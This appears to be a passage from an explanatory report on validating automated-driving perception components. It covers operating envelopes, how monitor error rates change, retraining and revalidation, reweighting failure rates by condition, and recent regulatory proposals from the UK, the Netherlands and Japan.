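Widening an envelope can add many cells. In the example with 1,024 cells, a fifth band for one parameter adds 256, while adding a sixth parameter with four bands instead brings the total to 4,096. Widening the envelope also changes what counts as a monitoring error. If developers extend it to include rain, refusing a rainy image, which used to be correct, becomes a false alarm. Engineers therefore have to recalculate a and m even if they have not changed the monitor.

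A vehicle's operating envelope can widen in a new city even if its written limits stay the same. The experts drafting the UN rules have discussed what a manufacturer must show when a vehicle's area of operation changes. In April 2026, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed changing a safety-case paragraph in the draft guidance that contained the condition "no new behaviours or traffic flows". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) shows that WMG wanted the paragraph to cover traffic density and new types of moving object too. For example, a car tested in a city without trams would encounter a new type of object in a city with them, even if the ODD listed the same roads and weather.

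Retraining is more disruptive because it can change the network's answer for any input. Three million failure-free hours with the old version are not direct evidence about the new one. Engineers can quickly rerun stored test cases on the new version, but if they keep adjusting the network until it passes, those cases are no longer an independent test. They also need test cases that the developers have never used.

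Fitting the same driving system to another vehicle raises a similar question. The UK has suggested approving automated driving systems separately from vehicles, so that a supplier would not have to repeat the whole assessment for every model. Manufacturers would still have to validate the system in each vehicle, which makes sense because a camera mounted higher or further forward captures a different image.

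If only the mix of conditions changes, engineers who have recorded the failure rate for each cell, and not just the average, can calculate the new average without new tests. Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 cases on rainy nights and once in 10,000 otherwise, and rainy nights grow from 1% to 5% of its cases. Its average failure rate rises by a third, from 0.000109 to 0.000145.

Reweighting earlier test results can't account for new kinds of vehicle or road sign, because those results don't include them. The National Academies recommend a continuous process in which operators detect new things, collect examples of them, retrain the component and change how the system responds. The component needs testing again after each round of retraining.

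Approval is slow if an authority has to examine every one of a model's frequent updates. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators instead check how a manufacturer manages its data, model development, testing and changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. The manufacturer would still have to measure each new version's failure rates, because a well-run process can produce a worse model. Japan has raised a further difficulty with end-to-end systems, in which one model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the car's path. Such a model has no separate sign detector that engineers could give a target like Pai's, so they would have to test the driving as a whole after an update.
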